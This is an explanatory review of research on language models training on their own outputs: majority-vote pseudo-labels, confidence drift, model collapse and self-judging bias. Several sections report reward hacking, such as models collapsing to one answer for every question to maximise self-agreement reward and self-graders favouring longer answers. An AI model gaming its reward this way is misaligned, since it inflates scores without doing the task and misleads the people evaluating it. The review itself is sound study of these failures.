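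### Selecting answers by majority vote

An early positive result came from Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and didn't use the true answers to the training questions:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each question, including its reasoning.
2. A program takes the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label.
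3. It keeps every response that reaches this answer and discards the others.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the responses that remain.

The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning, both for a single response and for a majority vote among several.

| Task | Single response | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.5% → 73.5% | 74.4% → 82.1% |
| Questions about a passage (DROP) | 70.6% → 76.2% | 78.2% → 83.0% |
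| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 86.4% → 93.0% | 90.0% → 94.4% |
| Whether one text follows from another (ANLI-A3) | 60.6% → 67.3% | 63.4% → 67.9% |

On math problems, a single response after training was about as accurate as a vote among the model's responses had been before training. The votes supplied labels that were more accurate than single responses, and the model learned to reach the same answers without voting. Voting also became more accurate after training, so the model did more than copy its labels.

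Wrong votes probably did limited damage because they had less weight. If 30 of the 32 responses to a question agree, the question contributes 30 responses to the training set, but if only 8 agree, it contributes 8. Huang and colleagues found that agreement was well calibrated on GSM8K, so fewer responses usually agreed on wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues ran only one round and didn't measure confidence in wrong answers, so their result doesn't show whether mistakes became entrenched. One sign of growing confidence is that the best sampling temperature for voting rose from 0.7 before training to 1.2 after it. The model's scores are divided by the temperature before they become probabilities, so higher temperatures make the output more varied. Huang and colleagues attribute the rise to lower entropy after training.

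### Five rounds without a filter

Sumit and colleagues measured confidence directly in a training loop that didn't use voting. In each round, Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, wrote one short answer to each of 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on those answers for two passes. The researchers tested it on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

After five rounds, accuracy had barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But among the fifth of questions on which the model was most confident, it fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, a difference of only 8 questions out of 120, averaged over three runs. A related measure that gives extra weight to the most confident answers also fell in every run, by more than chance would explain.

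Sumit and colleagues separate two properties of confidence. They call the overall level temperature because dividing all the scores by one number can correct it. If two options have scores of 4 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.98, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 0.88. The other, discrimination, is whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. They measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

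The original model's average confidence was 96.3%, which left little room for an increase. The researchers therefore used true answers to find a divisor (about 10.5) that calibrated this model, and applied the same divisor after five rounds. Average confidence was then 4.9 percentage points above accuracy. AUROC fell from 0.711 to 0.704, a change within the margin of error.

The model thus became more confident without becoming more accurate, and its most confident answers became less reliable. The training and test questions were different, so this was a general rise in confidence, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model became more confident in the specific wrong answers it was trained on.

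Sumit and colleagues attribute the rise to truncated sampling and repeated passes, without which training should be neutral on average. To compare the two causes, they changed each one and measured how much of its entropy the model kept from one round to the next.

| Training | Entropy kept per round |
| --- | --- |
| Two passes, truncated sampling (standard) | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
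| Two passes over half the answers, truncated sampling | 88.1% |
| One pass, truncated sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% |

Truncated sampling sharpens the model, which leads to more truncation in the next round. The sampler always picked the top token if its probability was at least 0.95, which was true of 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds. Sumit and colleagues attribute most of the sharpening to the second pass, but using a single pass also halves the amount of training. The run in the third row, which has the same number of training steps as one pass, achieves more than half of the improvement over the standard loop. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training less.

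Each of the two rows with exact sampling comes from a single run. In the last row, entropy stayed flat as predicted, but the model ended up 7.3 points underconfident on the test questions. Steady entropy in a model's own text therefore doesn't guarantee steady calibration on other text.

### Remedies for growing confidence

The table compares several remedies after five rounds, with results averaged over three runs. Drift is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, with the original divisor.

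| Training | AUROC | Drift | Accuracy on most confident fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before self-training | 0.711 | about 0 | 86.7% |
| Standard loop | 0.704 | +4.9 | 80.0% |
| One pass | 0.727 | −1.7 | 84.4% |
| Skipping tokens with probability above 0.9 | 0.714 | −1.9 | 83.1% |
| Bonus for higher entropy | 0.715 | 0.0 | 83.1% |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −13.2 | 90.8% |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | −6.9 | 88.3% |
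| True answers for half the questions | 0.720 | −19.0 | 88.1% |

The first three remedies kept confidence near its calibrated level but didn't clearly improve discrimination. Focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, improved discrimination, and so did training on two samples per question. Two samples that disagree train the model toward different answers, much as a soft label would. These two remedies made the model underconfident, though, and focal loss wasn't clearly better than training on half the data.

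This underconfidence is fairly easy to fix. After each round, the researchers chose a new divisor that brought the model's average entropy back to that of the calibrated starting model. With focal loss, this lowered the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 14.7 to 9.4 points and preserved the advantage in discrimination. Only the initial calibration needs true answers.

I would use these results mainly as a guide to what to measure. The differences are small, and Sumit and colleagues tested most remedies only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, though they repeated the main diagnosis on an 8-billion-parameter one. The loop also had no means of improving accuracy, so the remedies might work differently in a loop that included a vote or a check for correct answers.

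### Training on free-running text

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested self-training on general text instead of answers, using larger models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and was then trained on them in the same way as in its original training. They measured the average score on six benchmarks and the perplexity on the original training data, which rises with the average loss per token, so lower is better. These are the results when the models generated text from an empty prompt.

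| Round | 7B score | 7B perplexity | 13B score | 13B perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 11.34 | 64.5 | 9.32 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 11.65 | 64.2 | 9.96 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |

Average scores also fell when each generated text began with 3 or 64 tokens of real data. Perplexity improved only once, in the larger model's first round. Selecting the generated texts by perplexity didn't raise the 7B model above its starting score.

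As a control, the researchers trained the models on a billion tokens from an existing training corpus. This raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger one's at 65.3, so the generated text seems to have caused the decline.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on "human-designed, strategic synthetic pipelines that inject external intelligence". Their experiments support the claim that naive self-training doesn't help, but they didn't test a pipeline that does. Huang and colleagues relied on people for the questions and a few worked examples, but the vote used only the model's own responses, so "external intelligence" doesn't obviously describe it.

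### Models that judge their own answers

Many tasks, such as writing advice, have no short final answer to vote on. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model grade its own responses instead. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one from 0 to 5. The pseudo-label was a preference for the highest-scoring response over the lowest-scoring one, and training made the first more likely relative to the second.

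After two rounds of this, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. The model also got better at grading. Its rankings matched people's on 65.1% of pairs without the grading examples, 78.7% with them, and 81.7% after the two rounds, so most of the improvement in grading came from the human rankings in those examples.

The responses also became more than twice as long, and both people and language models often prefer longer answers. In a small blind comparison, the researchers agreed with GPT-4 that the model had improved. Accuracy on GSM8K, which doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

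The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says that a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and encourages reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing the task better. It describes a follow-up method, Meta-Rewarding, that also evaluates the judge's evaluations and trains on the results. If the same model evaluates its own evaluations, its mistakes can carry over into that step.

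*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how far models overrate their own work. It defines self-bias as the model's average score for its outputs minus the true score. In one test, models repeatedly revised their translations from Yoruba to English and kept a revision only if they scored it higher. For one sentence, a human rater gave GPT-4's successive versions −11, −12 and −11, where 0 is perfect, while GPT-4 gave them −11, −10 and 0. Over ten rounds of revision on 50 translations, GPT-4's average self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points.

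That test involved no training, but Xu and colleagues also examined the selection step that Yuan and colleagues use. When Llama 2 7B picked its best translation from a set, self-bias rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. Some of this rise would occur even with an unbiased judge. Suppose four responses all deserve a 3, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 3 and 4. Its errors average zero, but the response it selects is overrated by a point. With more candidates, the selected response tends to be overrated by more, and training on it would reinforce whatever misled the judge.

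Outside information helped. When a feedback model with access to a correct translation pointed out the errors, the revisions improved and self-bias fell.

### Do models prefer their own answers?

A model might overrate an answer because it wrote that answer or because the question is too hard for it to judge. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which models recognized and favored their own text, and fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, re-examined four such studies with a better control. When the judge's own answer was the worse of two, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the remaining one.

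On one set of general requests, Llama 3.1 8B assigned its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1% of being better, compared with about 32.3% for other models' inferior answers. Only the difference of 6.8 points is a preference for its own answers. Across the studies, controlling for how models rated other models' inferior answers removed about nine-tenths of the apparent preference, and roughly half the results were no longer statistically significant.

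Some self-preference remained, and on those requests it was larger in bigger Qwen2.5 models, reaching 11.9 points at 32 billion parameters. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, also found self-preference in most of its comparisons after accounting for human ratings and the preferences of unrelated judges.

For self-training, the 32.3% matters at least as much as the 6.8. A judge that can't recognize a bad answer will let it into the training data regardless of its source, and a model that answers a question wrongly is likely to have trouble judging answers to it.

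### How confirmation bias differs from model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in a generative model that trains repeatedly on generated data. Shumailov and colleagues brought it to wide attention in 2024 with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list three sources of error that add up over repeated rounds of training: finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training.

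Finite sampling alone can cause collapse, even if all the model's answers are accurate. Suppose a model writes only accurate articles about birds, and 1% of them are about kiwis. A random sample of 100 articles has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including none about kiwis. If it includes none, a new model that exactly reproduces the sample's proportions will never write about kiwis, and neither will later models trained the same way on its output.

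If such a loop never gets new data, it eventually produces only one outcome. According to Xie and Hu, the probability that a particular outcome is the one that remains equals its share at the start. Collapse can therefore turn into confirmation bias. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the wrong answer's average share over many loops stays at 60%, but each loop ends with the model certain of one answer, and in 60% of loops that answer is wrong. Real networks don't simply copy proportions, so they may not reach this extreme.

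A model's confidence in its mistakes can grow while it keeps the variety of its output and most of its accuracy. Nakamura and colleagues describe the falling scores they observed as collapse, but they found no consistent link between those scores and the variety of the generated text.

Truncated sampling contributes to both problems, because it removes rare continuations and makes the model more certain of common ones. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, Liu (2026) trained GPT-2 for ten rounds on its own output from truncated sampling. The model's perplexity on its own text fell by 68%, and question marks became 92% less frequent, while connecting words such as "however" more than doubled in frequency. Across five small models, a grammatical feature's complexity predicted its decline better than its rarity did. Finite sampling alone would mainly affect rare features,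 so it can't fully explain these losses.

Existing biases can also grow before general ability declines much. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) repeatedly trained a small model on the model's own generated biographies and tested how well it identified people's occupations. After one round, a measure of the accuracy gap between men's and women's biographies rose from 13.2 to 15.8, while the score on a general knowledge test barely changed (42.1 to 42.0). By the fifth round, the gap measure had risen to 19.4 and the test score had fallen to 32.1. With a different prompting method, the gap first grew and then returned almost to its starting level as the model became less accurate overall.

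A remedy for collapse may not help with overconfidence. Sumit and colleagues cite a proof that, in one setting, training only on a model's more confident outputs prevents collapse. In their own loop, keeping the more confident half of the answers left the model 4.6 points overconfident, while keeping a random half left it 0.3 points underconfident. They tested the confident half only once, but the result makes sense because a confidence filter selects the answers the model already favors most.

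## What happens when a language model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself usually makes it more accurate at first, sometimes by almost as much as rewarding it for correct answers. If training continues on a large set of questions, though, accuracy eventually falls while the reward keeps rising.

These methods use reinforcement learning. The model in training is called the policy, and each response it writes is a rollout. For every question, the policy writes a group of rollouts, and a program gives each one a reward and subtracts the group's average from it. If five of eight rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0, the average is 0.625. The five then count as +0.375 and the three as −0.625, so training makes the five more likely and the three less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, they all count as zero and the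 question doesn't change the model.

Many programs also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, where β sets the penalty's strength. The KL divergence is the average of log(policy's probability / starting model's probability) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero if the two models give the same probabilities.

### Rewards from votes and from certainty

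Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the majority vote as a reward. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program takes the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. It gives a reward of 1 to each response with that answer and 0 to the others.
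4. It updates the model using 32 of the responses, and the updated model votes on the next questions.

Huang and colleagues had also trained on majority votes, but for one round and with labels fixed in advance. In TTRL, the labels can get better or worse as the model changes. The table gives accuracy before and after training on AIME 2024 (30 hard competition problems), MATH-500 (easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

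| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

These are scores on the questions the models had just trained on, so they don't show how well the models would do on new ones. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

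Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues independently proposed the same reward in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), calling it Self-Rewarded Training. They tested it mainly on ordinary training sets, with separate test questions.

The vote is a useful reward at the start because it is often right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 responses to each MATH-500 question from a small Qwen model. Frequent answers were mostly correct, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between were mixed.

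Other methods skip the vote and reward the model for being certain. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared the majority vote with four rewards of this kind. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check against a known answer.) The four rewards are:

- **Self-certainty:** how far the model's next-token probabilities are from treating every token as equally likely, averaged over the response.
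- **Token-level entropy:** the average entropy of those probabilities, with a minus sign, so lower entropy earns more.
- **Trajectory-level entropy:** the average log probability of the tokens the model actually wrote.
- **Probability:** the probabilities of those tokens multiplied together.

All four are close relatives of entropy minimization, and none of them uses any information about whether the answer is correct.

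### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the majority-vote reward makes the model certain of whichever answer it first favored. They start from the usual objective,

average reward − β × KL divergence.

For a fixed reward, the best possible policy has a known formula:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The majority answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0. If the majority answer starts with probability p, its new probability is therefore

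p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.40, the right answer has 0.35, and many other wrong answers share the remaining 0.25. With β = 1, each fully optimized step multiplies the leading answer's probability by 2.72 before rescaling.

| Steps | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
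| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The right answer becomes less likely at the same rate as the remaining wrong answers, because they all receive the same reward. If the right answer had started at 0.40, it would have risen to 0.93 instead.

The calculation measures drift from the current policy at each step. If it measured drift from the starting model instead, the wrong answer's probability would stop at 0.64. The choice matters less than it seems, because He and colleagues' standard runs had no drift penalty. They also tried a penalty with β = 0.005, and at that strength the formula puts the majority answer's probability at practically 1 after a single fully optimized step.

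Real training takes small steps, so the theorem needs two assumptions. The majority answer must stay the same throughout, and each update must cover some minimum share of the distance to the fully optimized step. The majority answer's probability then converges to 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result. He and colleagues only sketch the proof for most of the certainty rewards, and they say self-certainty needs separate treatment.

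They checked the assumptions by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% at the first step to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. But their ordinary runs used only eight rollouts, so when two answers are close, chance can decide which one the model converges on. In the example above, the right answer would win the first vote of eight about 44% of the time if ties were broken at random.

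The theorem's biggest omission is transfer between questions. It assumes that only a question's own reward can change the model's answers to it, but all the questions share the same weights. If the answers to every question converged to the starting model's majority answer, the trained model would be as accurate as the starting model's majority vote. That would normally be an improvement over single responses, and it would rule out any collapse.

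Real models can end up well above or well below that level. He and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after TTRL on a set of competition problems. A vote among 1,024 responses from the starting model was 50.8% accurate, while single responses from the trained model were 68.1% accurate. So sharpening describes how training pushes the model's answers to each question, but large gains and collapses both depend on how training on one question changes its answers to others.

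Wilson and colleagues found signs of both sharpening and transfer in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, the accuracy of its single responses to MATH-500 questions rose by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 points when it trained on true answers. The accuracy of a vote among 64 responses rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 with true answers. Most of the benefit therefore came from making single responses agree with the vote. But of the 66 problems at the hardest level where the starting model's vote was wrong, 13 had a correct vote by the end, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model hadn't trained on those problems.

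### Rise and collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on others. At its peak, Self-Rewarded Training roughly doubled the model's starting accuracy on all three sets and essentially matched the best accuracy from training on true answers on two of them.

The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 problems, mostly from a competition training site. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on true answers kept improving the model. The reward and the KL divergence jumped at the same time as the fall, even though training included a small penalty on the divergence (β = 0.001). By the end, the model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Training on MATH, one of the other sets, for more than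 two passes also ended in collapse.

This is reward hacking, because a model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself and so earns the highest possible reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* described the same outcome in a model that answered "1" to nearly everything. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reported that accuracy dropped sharply in three Qwen models trained on majority votes, and it proposed a way to prevent the collapse.

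*When Self-Belief Misleads* gives more direct evidence that wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse. The votes' accuracy declined steadily before the model's performance dropped. When the researchers removed the wrong votes from training, which requires knowing the true answers, performance stayed stable. This is confirmation bias, because training on wrong votes leads to more wrong votes.

He and colleagues tested whether better settings could avoid the problem. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO with each of the five rewards, varying the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the penalty and the number of updates per batch. With the majority vote, splitting each batch into 64 separate updates caused a collapse within 20 steps. Using 32 rollouts per question instead of eight also made the model collapse sooner, within 180 steps, perhaps because a larger vote favors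 the leading answer more consistently. A penalty of β = 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Even in the most stable setting they found, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways:

- **Majority vote and self-certainty** declined slowly.
- **Probability** led to very short responses. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each earn a reward of 0.35, but 100 such tokens earn only 0.00003.
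- **Both entropy rewards** led to repetition. They average over the response, so a model can raise its score by repeating a phrase, since each repetition is easy to predict.

He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that settings only affect when it happens. But in their own experiments, self-certainty stayed stable for a full pass through the data regardless of the number of rollouts, though it barely improved the model. Their conclusion is better supported for the majority vote, which several groups have seen collapse on large datasets.

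They also trained the same model on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time, for 100 passes each, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. This is close to what the theorem predicts. It makes sense that the fit is best here, since the model has no other questions to learn from.

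### Why small datasets are safer

He and colleagues then varied the number of DAPO problems from 32 to 16,384, keeping training at 600 steps. Models trained on 32 or 128 problems didn't collapse, while those trained on 512 or more did. Both results held in repeated runs, three with 32 problems and three with 512.

With 32 problems per batch, a model sees each problem 600 times if it trains on a set of 32, but only about once if it trains on 16,384. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference. On a small set, the rollouts for each problem soon agree, so they all earn the same reward and training effectively stops. On a large set, the model keeps meeting new problems on which its rollouts disagree, so it is still rewarded for greater agreement. The easiest way to agree on problems it has never seen may be to give them all the same answer.

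In a related explanation, He and colleagues propose that the model memorizes answers to a few problems without changing its general behavior. After 600 training steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that stops receiving updates also stops diverging from the starting model.

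Either way, small training sets help explain why TTRL did well. Zuo and colleagues trained separately on each of its test sets, which had between 30 and 500 problems. A study by He and colleagues confirmed the pattern with 40 competition problems. Accuracy rose and then held steady, both on those problems and on AIME 2024. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 AIME problems, the model ended up giving a single answer to nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high. Even when accuracy is stable, though, training on a small set can leave the model certain of its wrong answers.

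### How wrong votes can still help

More surprisingly, training a model on its own wrong majority votes can improve its answers to other questions. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model trained on 32 DAPO problems chosen because its majority vote was initially wrong and more than 40% of its responses agreed with that vote. Apart from one or two correct votes in some early steps, all the pseudo-labels were wrong. The model's accuracy on two other sets of competition problems still rose.

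In a smaller test, researchers trained the model on six problems, one at a time. The answers that earned the highest reward were mostly wrong. Each time, the model learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. But its answers to those same two problems had also changed from wrong to right when it trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong pseudo-label still gives the correct reward to many responses, which they call a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer to a problem is 7, and a model's 20 responses include "12" three times, "7" once and 16 other wrong answers. The vote picks "12", so the program wrongly rewards those three responses and wrongly gives nothing to the "7". But it correctly gives nothing to the other 16, so 80% of the rewards are right. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME 2024, 92% of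 its rewards were correct even though only 37% of its votes were.

This can't be the whole explanation. The model initially solved only about 13% of these problems, so a program that never gave any reward would have been right about 87% of the time, not far below 92%, and taught the model nothing. In the example, training makes only three responses more likely, all of them wrong, and makes the single correct response less likely. The protection also disappears as the model's responses converge on one answer. If 18 of the 20 responses later say "12", one gives the correct answer, "7", and one gives another wrong answer, only 5% of the rewards are right.

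Transfer from correctly labeled questions is a better explanation when a batch contains enough of them. Wilson and colleagues examined 76 questions with wrong votes in the first training batch. They estimated that the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The other questions influenced the update far more than each question's own wrong label did.

But this explanation doesn't work for the 32 problems with wrong votes, because almost none of their labels were correct. The model may have learned something useful that doesn't depend on the answer, such as finishing its reasoning or putting the answer in the expected format. It may also have become more certain in general, which would help on any question where it already favored the right answer. He and colleagues prefer the second explanation, but their experiment doesn't rule out the first.

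### Do the gains depend on Qwen models?

*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, raised the possibility that labels hardly matter by training models on random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true answers. But Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

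The review describes three competing explanations. The first is that clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability, may favor what the model already tends to do, which for this model includes reasoning in computer code. The second is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The third is that strong models of any family can benefit from random rewards.

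Prompts also matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some earlier work left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and that Qwen's math models are very sensitive to such details. A model that starts with a low score because of its formatting can raise that score a lot without getting better at mathematics. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed greatly depending on whether the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a math problem, so some of the useful information can come from the prompt.

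This is a serious objection to much of the evidence above, since most of the experiments used Qwen models and many used MATH-500, but it probably doesn't explain all the gains. TTRL also improved Llama 3.1 8B by 15.1 points on MATH-500, along with other models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Wilson and colleagues compared the updates from different rewards on five models, including two from the Llama family. On average, majority-vote updates pointed in the same direction as updates from true answers, within the margin of error, while updates from random rewards had no consistent direction. The majority vote therefore carries information about correctness that a random reward lacks.

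In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suggest that the important difference between models is what they learned before reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen and Llama models with very few training questions, with wrong labels, and with rewards the models produced themselves. Qwen models generalized well in mathematics and science but not on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Llama models reached a high training reward faster but generalized poorly, often getting the right answer through reasoning that didn't support it.

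Rahman and colleagues then gave a small Llama model more pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuned it on worked-out reasoning, after which it generalized under all three kinds of weak supervision. The fine-tuning was essential, and the extra pretraining strengthened its effect. So the advantage isn't unique to Qwen, but it depends on abilities the model already has. TTRL's gains on Llama may look better than these results partly because Zuo and colleagues mostly tested each model on the questions it had trained on.

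### Using the collapse as a measurement

He et al. propose predicting how much a model would gain from training on true answers by measuring how long it takes to collapse when trained on majority votes. They record the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those from true answers and call it the Model Collapse Step.

Among seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, those that collapsed later generally gained more on AIME 2024 from training on true answers. The timing of collapse, or Model Collapse Step, predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's accuracy in one attempt with its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts. Measuring it for all seven models took 1.19 billion generated tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them on true answers.

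Seven models are too few to establish a precise relationship. With the fastest settings, three of them collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195, so the measure may mainly separate weak candidates from strong ones. As defined, it also requires true answers, because the program has to compare each reward with the correct one, although He and colleagues say it needs none. Someone without true answers could instead watch for a sudden jump in agreement, though agreement also rises when a model is learning the right answers.

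Larger models don't always collapse later. Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable longer than the 4-billion-parameter version, and a 3-billion-parameter math model based on Llama outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 steps. Earlier training seems to matter more than size. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, but a version fine-tuned on reasoning from a stronger model kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout the run.

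## Can language models limit the problem without outside answers?

Language models can limit confirmation bias without outside answers, but there is little evidence that they can prevent it indefinitely. The better methods are usually a few percentage points more accurate than majority voting and avoid its collapse for the length of a test, often only a few hundred steps. They change where the pseudo-labels come from, how much each response counts, or how quickly changes in the model affect its labels.

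### How confident mistakes earn too much reward

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, trace the problem to rewards that depend on the model's own confidence. When nearly all of a model's responses agree on the right answer, majority voting makes no reward errors. When they agree on a wrong answer, nearly every reward is wrong. The researchers track this with three measures:

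- **Noise** is the average of |r − r*|, where r is the reward used in training and r* is the reward that the true answer would give.
- **Coupling** is 1 minus the average of |r − r′|, where r′ is the reward the model would get from its own responses alone.
- **Skew** is the ratio of under-reward to over-reward, minus the ratio of right responses to wrong ones. A negative value means more over-reward than random errors would produce.

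Suppose a model writes ten responses to each of two questions. On the first, nine are right. On the second, seven give the same wrong answer, two are right and one gives a different wrong answer. Voting makes no errors on the first question. On the second, it rewards the seven matching wrong responses and gives nothing to the two right ones. Across both questions, noise is 9/20, or 45%, and skew is 2/7 − 11/9, or about −0.94. Coupling is 1, the maximum, because the model's own votes are the only source of reward.

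Tan and colleagues separated the effects by training a small Qwen model on synthetic arithmetic problems and altering rewards that were based on the true answers. More noise in the rewards lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same level of noise, over-reward did more harm than under-reward.

They also used true answers to fix some of the rewards during ordinary majority-vote training. Final accuracy was 57.6% without fixes, 74.8% after fixing every under-reward, 83.1% after fixing half the over-rewards and 96.0% after fixing every over-reward. This comparison partly reflects how common each type of error is, since a wrong majority always produces at least as many over-rewards as under-rewards.

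### Votes from more than one model

Their remedy, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), takes the vote from several copies of one model. In the standard version:

1. Two copies write eight responses each to a question.
2. A program averages the share of responses that each answer received from each copy, and picks the leading answer.
3. It gives each response a reward of (1 − α) × its answer's average share, plus α if it has the leading answer. Here α measures the copies' joint confidence in that answer.
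4. It selects responses for training, keeping fewer with the leading answer when α is low.
5. Each copy trains on its own half of the questions, using responses from both copies. After training, the researchers merge the copies into one model.

If the leading answer has a share of 0.6, another has 0.3 and α is 0.6, their rewards are 0.84 and 0.12 instead of 1 and 0. This reduces the effect of a wrong vote, but training still favors the leading answer because it has the higher reward.

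After training on DAPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 33.0% when trained with majority voting and 38.9% when trained with true answers. The gap between the method and true answers was much larger on the arithmetic problems, where two copies reached 69.2% and training with true answers reached 93.2%. With four copies, the joint vote alone raised accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 57.4% to 67.6%, and adding blended rewards and selection raised it to 71.5%.

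The copies start identical and differ only because they train on different questions and sample different responses. On DAPO, the joint vote was more accurate than the average copy by 0.5 points at the start, 4.9 points 40% of the way through training, and 2.1 points at the end. A longer run might eliminate the remaining advantage.

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, used four models from different developers instead: Qwen2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B, InternLM3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In their method, RLCCF, each model writes 16 responses to a question, and each response counts as a vote. The method weights a model's votes by the share of its responses that give its most common answer, so if 12 of the 16 agree, each vote counts 0.75. All four models then train on the winning answer.

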